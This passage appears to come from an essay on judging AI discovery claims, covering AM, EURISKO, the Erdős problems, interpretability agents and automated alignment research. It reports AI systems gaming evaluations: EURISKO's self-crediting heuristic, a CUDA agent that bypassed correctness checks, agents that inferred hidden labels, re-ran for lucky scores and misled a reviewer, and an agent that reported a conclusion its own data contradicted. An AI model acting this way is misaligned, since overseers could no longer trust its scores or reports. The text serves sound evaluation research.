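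Now suppose the makers gave the system the answer, so that an incapable system passes 80% of the time, as often as a capable one. The likelihood ratio is 1, so a pass is no evidence of capability, and she should still put the chance that the system is capable at 20%.

She usually will not know whether the answer leaked. If she thinks a leak is as likely as not, an incapable system passes 42.5% of the time, the ratio drops to about 1.9, and a pass raises her confidence only from 20% to 32%. A serious possibility of a leak therefore removes most of the evidence, even if a critic cannot prove that one occurred, and whoever reports the success is responsible for ruling it out.

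Graeme Ritchie, a researcher on creative computer programs, later proposed formal criteria for a similar purpose. He used the term "inspiring set" for the existing examples that guided a program's construction, whether its makers stored them in the program or only had them in mind. Some of his criteria measure how much of the inspiring set the program reproduces and how much of its output falls outside the set. Others measure the quality of the output outside the set, so a program cannot score well on them by repeating its sources or by producing new but poor output.

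By this standard, BACON.1's Kepler run contributes nothing new, because its developers used Kepler's law to generate the data. AM is harder to classify because arithmetic was outside its starting concepts but close to one of them, and a test of set membership does not measure closeness. A language model's inspiring set includes its training data, which outsiders usually cannot inspect and which may contain the answer to almost any question people have already settled.

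### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom has collected on a website since 2024. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom objected that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found the solutions in published papers, and the executive deleted the post.

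The fuller account that followed in November, *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), correctly lists the ten as previously published solutions that the model had located, in a section by Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke. Locating them was useful because Erdős's problems are scattered across many sources, and mathematicians had wasted time on some that others had already solved. But skill at locating published proofs is poor evidence that a model is good at devising new ones.

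Other results have been mixed in the same way. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of language models in mathematics, describes an AI screening of 700 conjectures that Bloom's site listed as open. Thirteen turned out to have answers, five of which seemed new and eight of which were already in the literature. The survey also tallies a community register of AI work on the problems up to the end of June 2026. People later found comparable literature for about three in ten of the contributions that needed little human help and had no known precedent at the time.

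The participants have become better at checking whether results are new. In January 2026, Harmonic's AI system Aristotle solved Erdős problem 728. A forum member who had found earlier solutions to other supposedly new AI results then searched the literature and found none for this one. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) presents the result as the first recognised case of an AI system solving an Erdős problem autonomously, with the caveat that no search can rule out an earlier solution.

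A result can also be new without being very original. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a selection of the most interesting Erdős problems still open, describes many of those AI had already solved as obscure, with solutions that were simple variations on well-known techniques. It lists three exceptions, including the unit distance conjecture. The Erdős episode shows why someone should search the literature before a result is announced, but it is no guide to what AI systems can do now, because they have since proved results that were not in the literature.

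A correct result is not necessarily new. In *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), referees reviewed AI-written proofs much as they would for a journal. All three reviewers of one solution asked for minor revisions because it did not cite similar arguments in the literature. One said such an omission would be "serious and very concerning" if the system had known of the earlier work. Without the citations, a reader who does not know the field would credit the system with the whole argument.

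### Agents that explain known circuits

Interpretability is the branch of alignment research that studies what happens inside a model. Part of its work is explaining circuits, small groups of components that work together on a particular job. The best-known circuit performs indirect object identification, which means completing a sentence such as "After Ann and Bob left the shop, Bob handed the bag to" with "Ann". Researchers have published a component-by-component description of this circuit in GPT-2 Small, so it makes a convenient rediscovery test.

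Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and tested it on six published circuit analyses. They gave it the components of each circuit, and it had to work out what each component did. The agent proposed hypotheses, chose experiments and revised its ideas, using 6,382 tool calls in all. GPT-5 then compared its explanations with those of the human experts. The agent looked competitive, though its explanations did not match the experts' perfectly.

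Haklay and colleagues' further tests weakened that impression. They gave the same model a fixed batch of experimental results and asked it to explain them in one pass. It did about as well as the agent, so a good score was no evidence that the agent could design experiments. Guessing was also fairly easy, because GPT-5 had to match each explanation to one of two to seven published descriptions. When the researchers asked Claude what it knew about the indirect-object circuit, it listed the components and their functions without running any experiments.

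Claude knew the published findings, but nothing in its work made this obvious. It never mentioned that it recognised the task, its explanations mostly avoided the original paper's terms, and it still made mistakes. A reader looking for signs of copying would probably have judged the work original.

Haklay and colleagues then tested whether Claude was only reciting from memory. They shuffled the experimental results at random and mixed them with the real results in increasing proportions. If Claude had relied on memory alone, this would have made little difference. Its accuracy fell sharply once shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, so it was using the experiments. Below that level its accuracy barely changed, which could mean either that Claude was filling the gaps from memory or that it could still see the pattern.

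They also tried a measure that needs no published answer. If two components do the same job, swapping them should hardly affect the model's behaviour, so a good explanation should group interchangeable components together. The experts' groupings beat the agent's average on all five circuits tested this way, although the agent's best run beat the experts on three. The comparison with published explanations had made the agent look closer to the experts than it usually was. The published explanations were not fully reliable either. In a different model, one component described as attending to the previous word attended most strongly to that word in only 42% of 150 new examples.

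Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, found a more worrying case. An agent set out to replicate the indirect-object result and reported that its evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis. In its own test, the circuit it identified retained −4.2% of the full model's preference for the right name, which means the circuit slightly favoured the wrong one. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent remembered the published conclusion and reported it despite the data. Memory may not be the whole explanation. On a question with no published answer, another agent called a circuit important although removing it did only 0.73 times as much damage as removing components at random. An examiner who checked only the conclusion of the indirect-object study would have marked it correct.

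### How new the August methods were

The agents in the August study worked from a literature survey that they could add to. Chen and colleagues found that the methods for each failure mostly followed the dominant published approach. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, as a 2023 paper had suggested. For power seeking, 95% trained the model to prefer one answer over another, mostly with one standard technique.

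On jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues widened the search by starting five agents from five different human proposals, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods. The human proposals were also not especially original. The best human idea and the best agent idea for deception cite the same earlier paper on consistency training.

The 98% figure makes the agents' work look less original than it was. When Chen and colleagues restricted them to plain training on example answers, the best method for reducing sycophancy closed 4.5% of the gap to a perfect score, or 6.0% with public data only. Adding a technique that trains the model to imitate its own word probabilities, and not just its chosen words, raised this to 18.7%. The unrestricted winner reached 26.4% by also adjusting the internal activity of the model being imitated to make it less sycophantic. Each condition was run only once,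 so the exact figures are uncertain, but the agents clearly gained a lot by combining familiar techniques, which is what much human research in machine learning does.

Chen and colleagues also tried to force originality. In two further runs, an agent could train a model only if a Claude judge with web access rated the proposed method as sufficiently surprising. On a scale from 1 to 100, the winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. The human ideas scored 36 and 41, respectively. The agents could resubmit rejected proposals as often as they liked, so some increase was almost guaranteed, and Claude models also gave the final novelty scores.

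On the benchmarks, the more novel methods did as well as the ordinary ones or better. In the separate Petri audits, the novel method for power seeking was much safer than the ordinary one, but the novel method for sycophancy was less safe than its ordinary counterpart and barely safer than no training. Two cases are too few for a general rule, but they show that the agents can produce more novel methods when required to, and that this does not always help. By the same novelty scores, the agents' ordinary winning methods were already about as novel as the human ideas, so a critic who dismisses those methods as derivative must say the same of the 28 researchers' ideas.

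The April experiment is harder to explain as retrieval. The best of the four published methods recovered 0.23 of the performance gap after tuning, and the agents reached 0.97. If those four fairly represent the literature, an agent that only looked up and tuned a known method should have scored much closer to 0.23. The agents may still have taken most of their methods' components from the literature, but it does not seem to have contained the complete methods.

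### When novelty matters

Who first thought of a method doesn't matter to a laboratory deciding whether to use it on a sycophantic model. The laboratory needs to know whether the training reduces sycophancy, whether the improvement lasts, and how the training affects the model's other abilities. An earlier publication can even help, because other people have already found some of the side effects. For example, the best human proposal for reducing deception could cite a trial of a closely related method on the same model. That trial raised the model's resistance to sycophancy from 49% to about 62%, but also found that training on outdated answers from another source damaged the model's abilities.

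Even without evidence of novelty, a laboratory could also conclude that agents are good at finding, adapting and testing known methods. That ability would be valuable in itself if many published fixes have never been tried on the models that need them.

Novelty matters when someone uses the result to predict how agents will handle a failure that nobody has studied. Chen and colleagues name unknown and rare failures as a weak point of their approach, since there are no benchmarks for the agents to work on. There may also be no published fix to adapt. Novelty matters for forecasts of faster progress too. If agents mainly work through a stock of existing ideas, their early gains will come quickly and then slow down as the stock runs out, unless they or their human colleagues add to it.

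These larger conclusions require two comparisons. One is with the score of the closest published method after competent tuning on the same test, which the April experiment included. The other is with the score of the same model when it cannot choose its own experiments. If that restricted model does nearly as well as the full agent, as Claude did on the published circuits when given a fixed batch of results, the agent's score is weak evidence of its ability to design experiments.

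## How much of the result came from people? Tracing selection before, during and after the run

A method can be new and effective even if much of its success came from the people working with the agent. They may have picked a problem that suited the agent, given it a promising start, corrected it during the run, or published the best of many runs. This doesn't make the method any worse, but it affects what a reader can expect from the agent when it has less help.

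Stephen Wolfram met Lenat at the start of the 1980s, and Lenat told him that AM had discovered nontrivial theorems. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) recalls asking, "What did you put in? What did you get out?" These are good questions, but a program's maker may not think of everything he put in, so going through the work one stage at a time makes it easier to find what people contributed.

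### Five places to look

1. **Problem.** Who chose it, and did they choose it because it mattered or because it suited the system?
2. **Data and tests.** Who collected the examples, and what did they clean, balance or throw away?
3. **Representation.** What concepts, notation, code and literature did the system start with, and how many steps separate them from the result?
4. **Steering.** While the system ran, did anyone suggest a direction, delete bad ideas, answer its questions or change its instructions?
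5. **Reporting.** How many runs and outputs were there, and who picked and named the ones on show?

At each stage, it helps to ask whether the person making the choice already knew the answer, as BACON's developers did when they prepared its data. The best evidence comes from changing the choice and running the system again. If an agent scores 70 from a starting point a researcher chose and 68 from a random one, the researcher's choice added little. If it scores only 30 from the random one, most of the result depended on that choice, even if the agent's later work was clever.

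### The audit of AM

*AM: a case study in AI methodology* (Ritchie and Hanna, 1984) was the most thorough early attempt to trace a discovery program's results to their causes. Ritchie and Hanna compared the claims Lenat made for AM in his dissertation with the rules and mechanisms he described there. Some heuristics that AM would have needed were missing from the published list, and it was unclear how several mechanisms worked. They called AM's techniques "somewhat obscure in spite of the impressive performance" and used the program as an example of how AI researchers built impressive programs without stating clearly what made them work.

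Lenat drafted a reply in October 1982, nearly two years before the article appeared. He strongly agreed with its moral and only wished its authors had dissected somebody else's program. He admitted some sloppiness and confirmed that they had guessed correctly where his description was unclear. The 243 heuristics in the dissertation were really about 150 pieces of code, some very large, which he had split up for presentation. He defended his account of how AM chose its tasks, but conceded that he had not described the rules in enough detail. He also wrote that the obscure parts, which built and tested small pieces of code, were central to how AM worked.

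These details affect the credit because a heuristic can contain a discovery. "Look at extreme cases" is general advice, but a rule that applies in only one situation, and produces the natural numbers there, may have been written by someone who knew where the program ought to go. Haase, who partly rebuilt AM, found that the rule behind its step from bags to numbers fired only once. As Lenat had written it, the rule could not have been useful again. This doesn't prove that he wrote it to produce numbers, but a reader would want to know when he added it and why.

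Looking back on AM in 1983, Lenat acknowledged that its apparently general heuristics might merely have encoded known mathematics, though he strongly believed that they did not. His best evidence was an experiment in plane geometry. He gave AM definitions of points, lines, angles and triangles but no new heuristics, and it arrived at the concepts of congruent and similar triangles.

Other readers had similar trouble separating results from presentation. Bobrow (1981) complained to Lenat in an email, *Your Paper on Heuristics*, that the paper read "like an ARPA proposal" (ARPA, an American defence agency, funded much of the field) and that the advertising obscured the results. A decade later, Ritchie (1991) observed in *Learning from am* that very little research had built on AM's apparent breakthrough and that AM's behaviour had been difficult to replicate or extend.

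### The run on show

Lenat's dissertation discloses more about selection than many later announcements do. *Results* (1976), its chapter on what AM did, lists the tasks in one run and describes that run as perhaps the best overall. AM's few "very best" discoveries came from other runs. A typical run took about an hour of computing, and the project used about 500 hours, so there could have been hundreds of runs.

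Lenat wrote that AM received no help from the user in this run, but the task list records that the user gave it three algorithms, for square roots, factorisations and divisors. AM already had slow methods for all three, so the algorithms made it faster but didn't introduce the concepts. Soon after it received the faster way to list divisors, though, AM found the primes by looking at numbers with two divisors.

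The user also named AM's results. AM produced a class of bags containing only the symbol T, and Lenat renamed it "Numbers". Haase points out that Lenat supplied the connection between these bags and the meaning of number. Lenat also named two patterns the program had found "unique factorization theorem" and "Goldbach's conjecture". The names are accurate, but they make each step look more deliberate than it was. A useful check is to read the output in the program's own terms before reading the names people gave it.

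### Lenat's tests of his own program

Unlike most of his contemporaries, Lenat changed parts of AM to see what happened. The table below summarises the tests in *Results*. "Worth" is a number from 0 to 1,000 that Lenat assigned to each starting concept to rate its value, and the "agenda" is AM's ranked list of things to do next.

| Change | What happened |
|---|---|
| Give all 115 starting concepts the same worth | Much the same major discoveries in the same order, but about three times slower |
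| Pick at random from the top 20 or so tasks | About three times slower, with erratic changes of subject |
| Keep every task, pick any at random, and start all worths equal | At least a hundred times slower, with no sensible direction |
| Remove the concept of equality | Never reached numbers |
| Add a way of pairing the members of two sets | Reached multiplication by a new route and explored it further |
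| Let a person guide it | Usual discoveries about twice as fast, and a few extra ones |

The first two tests are good evidence that AM's results did not depend on carefully chosen numbers. The fourth test shows how much they depended on the starting concepts. Without the concept of equality, AM mostly produced results about different kinds of collection, which Lenat described as boring. He concluded that AM was "minimally competent", meaning that removing any knowledge made it look much less intelligent, while adding some made it look slightly more so.

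He did not test the heuristics as systematically, although the dispute was about them. He explained that some had never fired and that he had added others to correct specific problems, which would return if he removed them. He did suggest a suitable experiment, which was to stop AM just before a big discovery, remove the rule it was about to use, and see whether it still made the discovery. For the step from bags to numbers, that experiment would have been better evidence than any argument about how general the rule looked.

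### LISP as a source of AM's power

By 1983 Lenat had found a human contribution that neither he nor his critics had fully appreciated. He had written AM in LISP, then the standard language of AI research. AM stored each mathematical concept as a short LISP program and formed new concepts by altering the code. Lenat now thought this worked only because LISP and mathematics are so closely related that small changes to the code for one useful concept often produce another.

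AM's route to numbers is a good example. A LISP test for whether two lists are equal has two parts:

1. Check that the first elements match.
2. Apply the whole test again to the rest of both lists.

If a program deletes the first part, the remaining code only checks that both lists end at the same point, so it tests whether they have the same length. If it deletes the second part, the code compares only the first elements. AM produced both variants, along with some useless ones. "Same length" was the important one, because it ignores what is in a list and considers only the number of elements. The rule that Haase examined then replaced every element with a T, which gave AM one standard list for each length. Lenat called these lists numbers.

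If someone had written the equality test differently, there might have been no such easy step. Lenat's choice of LISP put arithmetic close to AM's starting point, though he did not choose it to make AM look clever. When he applied the same kind of editing to heuristics, it almost always produced useless rules or worse. He therefore built a new language for EURISKO in which small changes to a heuristic usually made sense. Lenat and Brown acknowledged in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that this raised a question about "where the meaning really resides" in concepts that an AI program discovers.

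The explanation was plausible, but Lenat offered others before and after it. *Lenat's AM program* (Dietterich, 1987) lists three. Lenat first credited the heuristics, then the representation, and in 1987 he and Edward Feigenbaum blamed the limits of AM and EURISKO on their lack of common-sense knowledge. Nobody had tested any of these explanations rigorously. Dietterich's own hypothesis was that AM's operations for making new concepts generated so many interesting ones that even a brute-force search would find them with a tolerable amount of computation. Some evidence came from Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon, whose set of operations reached addition, multiplication, square roots, logarithms and more by brute force, without altering the code of the starting concepts.

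If Dietterich was right, most of the credit belongs to whoever chose the operations, and AM's heuristics mainly saved time. Lenat's random version was at least a hundred times slower, but that doesn't show whether Dietterich was right, because he also expected an unguided search to be slower. Dietterich called AM a success for AI but a "methodological failure", because more than ten years later nobody knew why it had worked.

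### EURISKO and the 60/40 split

EURISKO's victories in the *Traveller* tournament are a clearer case in one respect, because nobody connected with the program had played the game before the first tournament, so nobody could have given it a winning strategy. People still contributed a great deal. Lenat chose a game with a huge number of legal fleets that few people had explored, because he thought such fields suited the program. He and his colleagues added 146 concepts by hand to describe the game's rules, and he supplied a reasonable starting fleet of 20 large ships.

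EURISKO then altered the fleet, simulated battles between the versions, and drew design rules from the results. After 1,300 hours of computing, it ended with 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. Every 12 hours or so, Lenat went through the program's heuristics, deleted those he considered invalid or undesirable, and rewarded those he understood and liked. At that rate, he would have stepped in about a hundred times. He credited 60% of the win to himself and 40% to EURISKO, and said that neither could have won alone.

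Lenat was generous to publish the split, and few others have done so. But if neither he nor EURISKO could have won alone, the whole win depended on each of them, and the percentages don't mean much. Somebody could instead have measured how EURISKO did with weekly reviews, with another person's reviews, or with none. By Lenat's account, the program found all the innovative designs, many of them loopholes in the rules, and recognised the significance of most of them. He caught errors that it would have corrected only after wasting a lot of time. This suggests that he mostly made it faster, but he reported no run without his reviews.

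### What people contributed in 2026

In both of Anthropic's studies, people did most of the work at the first two stages. For the April experiment, Wen and colleagues chose the models, built the three testbeds, and removed patterns that would have let the agents guess the labels. In the coding testbed, for example, they balanced correct and incorrect solutions at every level of difficulty so that the agents couldn't guess a label from difficulty alone.

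Chen and colleagues chose the ten failures for the August study, and people inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses before accepting a benchmark. They accepted a pairing of model and failure only if the untrained model scored between 0.05 and 0.9 on every benchmark, and then chose the model with the most room to improve. These choices are sensible, but they favour large gains, so a developer whose model already does fairly well should expect smaller ones.

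An experiment in the August study indicates how much the choice of benchmarks mattered. Three teams of eight agents worked on jailbreaks, each team using one benchmark instead of the usual set. The median agent's best method closed 69%, 24% or 79% of the gap, depending on the benchmark. Chen and colleagues tested each team's best method on benchmarks that the team had not used. On average, the scores were within three percentage points of the untrained model's. The agents were as capable as those in the main study, but they lacked the varied set of tests that people had put together, and their methods barely helped on other benchmarks.

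The evidence on steering is mixed. In April, Wen and colleagues gave each agent in a team of nine a different research direction and ran another team without directions. The directed team improved much faster and finished with a higher PGR, while the undirected agents soon converged on a few approaches, such as training the student on its own answers. But in preliminary trials, agents did worse with more detailed guidance, which made them follow a fixed sequence of steps or choose from a list of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance.

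In August, human guidance made no detectable difference. Chen and colleagues found that 30 runs started from one human idea each performed about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction, on the same failures and models. For jailbreaks, they also compared teams given no human idea, one shared idea, or five different ones, with seven runs of each kind. The teams given no idea finished slightly ahead, though within the margin of error.

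Chance may explain some of the difference, since the April comparison involved only two teams, and so could the newer model the August agents ran on. The most interesting possibility is that the August agents already had directions, because every run began with a survey of published methods. In a separate test on sycophancy, removing that survey reduced the share of the gap closed from 29% to 21%, although each figure comes from a single run. Chen and colleagues point out that guided and unguided runs read the same literature, so the comparison tests only whether one more human idea helps an agent that already has many.

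This still differs from the older cases. Lenat could make AM twice as fast by guiding it, and by his own account EURISKO could not have won without him. The August agents gained nothing from experienced researchers' proposals, though they still relied on people to choose the benchmarks.

### The best of 150 attempts

Selection at the reporting stage can create an apparent success even if nobody has any insight at all. Every test score contains some luck, because a different set of questions would have given a slightly different score. The standard error measures the typical size of that luck. When someone tries many methods and reports the highest score, the winner is likely to be one that was lucky:

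expected best score = true score + c × standard error

This holds for equally good methods whose luck is independent and normally distributed. The multiplier c rises with the number of attempts, from 0 for one attempt to about 1.0 for the best of four, 1.5 for the best of ten, and 2.6 for the best of 150.

Suppose an untrained model answers 60% of a benchmark's questions correctly, and an agent tries 150 training methods that have no effect. The benchmark has 200 questions, roughly the average in the August study.

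- The standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 200), or about 3.5 percentage points.
- The best of the 150 methods should score about 60 + 2.6 × 3.5 = 69%.
- It therefore appears to close 9 points of the 40-point gap to a perfect score, or 23%.
- On 200 new questions, its expected score is 60% again.

The bias in the August study was probably smaller. Most agents had to improve on at least three benchmarks at once, which is harder to do by luck. With three independent benchmarks like the one above, the average score of the luckiest method would rise by about 5 points (13% of the gap) instead of 9, and the geometric mean could not rise by more. The methods also faced the same questions, so they shared some of the luck. A boost of this size would matter a lot to the 26% reported for sycophancy but very little to the 96% for reward hacking.

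The comparison with people needs a similar correction. There were thirty human ideas for seven failures, or about four per failure, so luck also raised the best human idea's score, but by less. Even if every idea on both sides had been equally good and every score equally noisy, we would expect the agents' best idea to beat the best human one by about 1.6 standard errors.

Chen and colleagues collected some evidence on how much of the winning methods' success came from selection. For two failures, they ranked the methods by benchmark score and ran separate Petri audits on four methods from different parts of the ranking. On deception, a method from the middle of the ranking scored 5.4, about as safe as the winner at 5.7. On prompt injection, the middle method improved the score by 6.2 points, compared with 6.6 for the winner. The winners may have ranked higher on the benchmarks because of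 luck or because they fit the benchmarks too closely. Since the middle methods did about as well in the audits, the evidence for the agents' ability doesn't rest on one lucky attempt, but the evidence for choosing the top method over the others is much weaker.

AI agents can also do this selecting. In April, some agents trained the same model with many random seeds (the arbitrary numbers that determine how training starts), picked the best-scoring version and used it to train the next. In August, 26 of the 39 methods flagged as cheating involved resubmitting the same model in the hope of a better score, and one lucky re-run reached the top three on its leaderboard. Readers therefore need to know how many times people or AI agents asked for a score.

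### Fixing the write-up and testing the winner again

Medicine and psychology have struggled with selective reporting for decades. Their main remedy is preregistration, publicly recording what a study will test and how before seeing the results. Psychologists have also introduced registered reports, in which a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study whatever it finds. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared registered reports with ordinary articles. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of 152 ordinary articles but in only 44% of 71 registered reports. Some of that gap may reflect what people choose to register, since 41 of the registered reports were attempts to replicate earlier findings. Even among the other 30, only half supported their first hypothesis.

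*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) reports a similar drop across 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register that outcome in advance, only two (8%) did. Ordinary treatment also improved over those years, which makes a further benefit harder to show, so registration may not explain the whole drop. But 12 of the later trials found a benefit on some other outcome. Without registration, the researchers could have presented those benefits as the main results.

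The August study used part of this remedy. Each agent wrote a short paper before training, and the system froze it so that the agent could not invent a better rationale afterwards. A Claude model then compared the paper with the code and rejected the submission if the two differed materially or if the paper left out a detail needed to reproduce the run. Ritchie and Hanna had to look for such discrepancies years later, without the code.

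However, a frozen description does not remove the luck involved in picking the best of 150 attempts. It fixes what each method is, but not which method the researchers will report or how well they expect it to do. To fix those as well, they need to say in advance how they will choose the winner, publish the scores of all the attempts, and test the winner once on material that played no part in the choice. That test takes little compute because it involves one model instead of 150. Chen and colleagues ran such a test on the small models with Petri, but the 65% from the trial on Claude Opus 4.8 still needs one.

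Full reporting should be easier with agents than with people. Wen and colleagues point out that researchers usually publish only their successes, whereas agents record every negative result and dead end by default. AM's critics had only a dissertation and a selected run to work from. Lenat's files, including the code for AM and EURISKO, were password-protected on a Stanford archive until his death in 2023, according to *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*. An enthusiast has since run EURISKO with almost no changes, so someone may yet test how well it performs without a person reviewing its heuristics every 12 hours.

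An agent's log starts after people have finished setting up the experiment, so it leaves out the testbeds they abandoned, the instructions they rewrote, and the trial runs that led to those changes. Wen and colleagues, for example, settled on vague directions and no fixed workflow after many development runs. To work out how much people contributed, a reader also needs a dated list of every change they made to the task, the instructions or the scoring, with the result that prompted it.

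## Who set the test and who marked it?

A record of every attempt is only as useful as its scores, and each of the three kinds of self-grading can distort them in a different way.

A system that influences its own score can score highly for work that fails. People usually discover this when they repeat the test on equipment the system had no access to. A related model marking the work may overlook mistakes that it would have made itself. Comparing its verdicts with those of human experts or unrelated models can reveal these. Developers may, in good faith, write a test that suits their system or count doubtful answers as correct. An outsider can detect this by setting a new test and marking it independently.

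### EURISKO's ratings and the war game's rules

EURISKO rated its own heuristics on a scale up to 1,000. One of the first it created, H59, quickly reached 999. Lenat examined it excitedly but at first could not see what it did so well. He eventually found that whenever EURISKO made a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

This kind of trick was hard to prevent because the heuristics had access to EURISKO's code, including any safeguard Lenat might add. So he put a small layer of code where the rest of the program could not change it. He had looked into H59 only because its rating was so high, and he might never have done so if the rating had stopped at 700.

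A protected layer does not help when the test has gaps. The *Traveller* tournament had independent organisers and real opponents, and EURISKO could not alter the rules, but it could look for odd consequences of them. A hit on a ship's crew cut their number to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, so the ship fought on as before. Another of its ships was so small and agile that ordinary weapons could not hit it. A losing side could leave that ship at the front while the others withdrew for repairs, and then start the battle again.

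Lenat wrote that little of what EURISKO found might apply to real naval design, which did not bother him because he was trying to win the tournament. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, making many of EURISKO's best designs illegal or useless. Its main ship in 1981 had been slow and heavily armoured, but most of its 1982 ships were very fast and had no armour. A sound principle of naval design should not reverse when a tournament's rules change. EURISKO won in both years, which is good evidence that it could exploit an unfamiliar set of rules, but not that it knew anything about ships.

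### The AI CUDA Engineer's speed-ups

In February 2025 Sakana AI, the company behind The AI Scientist, announced the AI CUDA Engineer, an agent that rewrites kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on a graphics chip. The company claimed that its kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than ordinary code written with PyTorch, a standard toolkit. Outsiders could not confirm this. According to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company admitted later that month that the agent had found a flaw in the evaluation code. In a number of cases, the flaw let the agent avoid the check for correct answers, so a kernel could be counted as fast even if its answers were wrong.

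Sakana's own researchers later measured the effect of such flaws. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran an agent on 200 tasks from KernelBench, the usual public test of this skill. The average speed-up was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 times when they left out the tasks with exploitable flaws. Some kernels that passed KernelBench's checks had fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. A real speed-up of 1.49 times is still useful, so the first announcement overstated the achievement, but the approach had some merit.

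Other tests have similar gaps. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, audited 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks for agents that work at the command line. Leading models could cheat on 323 of them (16%) when given only the task description. That figure is the share of tasks on which cheating is possible, not how often agents cheat in practice. Two widely used coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, did cheat on *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark designed to measure reward hacking.

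An implausible number is often the first clue that a result is wrong. *KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, tightened the benchmark's tests and added advice on checking whether a claimed speed makes sense. A chip can do only so many operations a second, so some claims can be ruled out without reading the code. Alignment scores have no such physical limit. A model that closes 96% of the gap on a reward-hacking benchmark may be much safer or may have learned something peculiar to the benchmark, and readers can't tell which from the score alone.

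### Shortcuts in the April and August studies

The April agents had no access to the correct labels, but Wen and colleagues caught them using several kinds of shortcut. The agents exploited patterns in the data, selected lucky runs, worked out hidden labels from changes in the score, and tested candidate solutions directly instead of learning from the weak teacher. The researchers had predicted none of these shortcuts, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones.

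Limiting submissions worked only when the limit was very strict, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours. Under any looser limit, the agents planned their submissions more carefully but still used the same shortcuts.

The second, less familiar test set did not reveal the problem either. In mathematics and coding, methods that relied on patterns in the data also did well on that set, presumably because it contained the same patterns. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing agents' methods on entirely new datasets. Their best method worked on new datasets in mathematics and coding, which is better evidence for it than its score of 0.97 on the chat data.

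The August study closed some of these routes. The agents submitted a trained model instead of answers to individual test items, and the evaluator ran it on questions they never saw. Chen and colleagues stored the held-out data under a separate user account that the agents had no permission to read, which extended the idea of Lenat's protected layer to the test questions. The evaluator returned only overall scores.

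After each run, Claude models searched the agents' records for cheating. They flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. Two-thirds of these were the lucky re-runs described earlier. Ten involved training data that copied a benchmark's format, and eight involved attempts to mislead the model that reviewed proposals. Some methods fell into more than one group. No flagged method was a reported winner, and none that involved copying or misleading scored in the top three.

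The 2.4% covers only the cheating that the monitor caught. If it caught half, the true rate would be 4.9%. Some agents were easy to catch because they wrote down what they were doing. One described its re-runs as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent more intent on its score might manipulate the evaluation or tamper with the scoring.

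Results can be distorted without cheating. In the week-long runs on larger models, the evaluator rejected any model that refused harmless requests clearly more often than the untrained model did. Both winners only just passed, like EURISKO's crews of 101, which were also at the edge of what the rules allowed. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the lower end of the winner's margin of error was exactly at the limit, and on the 72-billion-parameter model, the winner passed by 0.001 on a ten-point scale.

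If higher safety scores tend to come with more refusals, choosing the highest-scoring model that passes will usually select one close to the refusal limit, even if no agent planned it. A developer who cares about refusals should measure them again on new requests before using that model.

### The AI Scientist's automated reviewer

The AI Scientist came with a language-model reviewer that reads a finished paper and recommends acceptance or rejection. *The AI Scientist* (2024) reported that this reviewer agreed with a conference's decisions on 70% of papers, compared with 73% for human reviewers in a separate experiment. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, tested a newer version that combines five reviews into one decision. They judged it comparable to human reviewers, based partly on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of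 accepted papers that a reviewer would accept and the share of rejected papers that it would reject.

The errors behind the two similar scores are very different:

| | Human reviewers | Automated reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects a paper that the conference accepted | 52% | 17% |
| Accepts a paper that the conference rejected | 17% | 45% |
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 69% |

Suppose an agent writes 100 papers, ten of which a conference would accept. At these rates, the automated reviewer accepts about 49 papers, eight of them good, while human reviewers accept about 20, five of them good. The automated reviewer is useful to someone who wants to miss as few good papers as possible. But its approval of any one paper is weaker evidence of quality, because it is only about 1.8 times as likely to accept a good paper as a bad one (0.83 ÷ 0.45), compared with 2.8 times for human reviewers. On papers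 from 2025, which the model could not have seen in training, its rate of wrong acceptances was 52%. The human figures come from a different set of papers, so the comparison is rough.

Yamada and colleagues also used the automated reviewer to measure progress. Its ratings rose when The AI Scientist ran on newer models or had more computing power. The papers may have improved, but newer models also write more fluently, and a reviewer given the paper but not the experiments may rate fluent writing more highly.

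Their test with human reviewers was the workshop submission described earlier, in which one of three papers scored above the threshold. They had picked the three from a larger set. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so an average author with three papers would expect about two acceptances. The team's own researchers judged none of the three good enough for the main conference.

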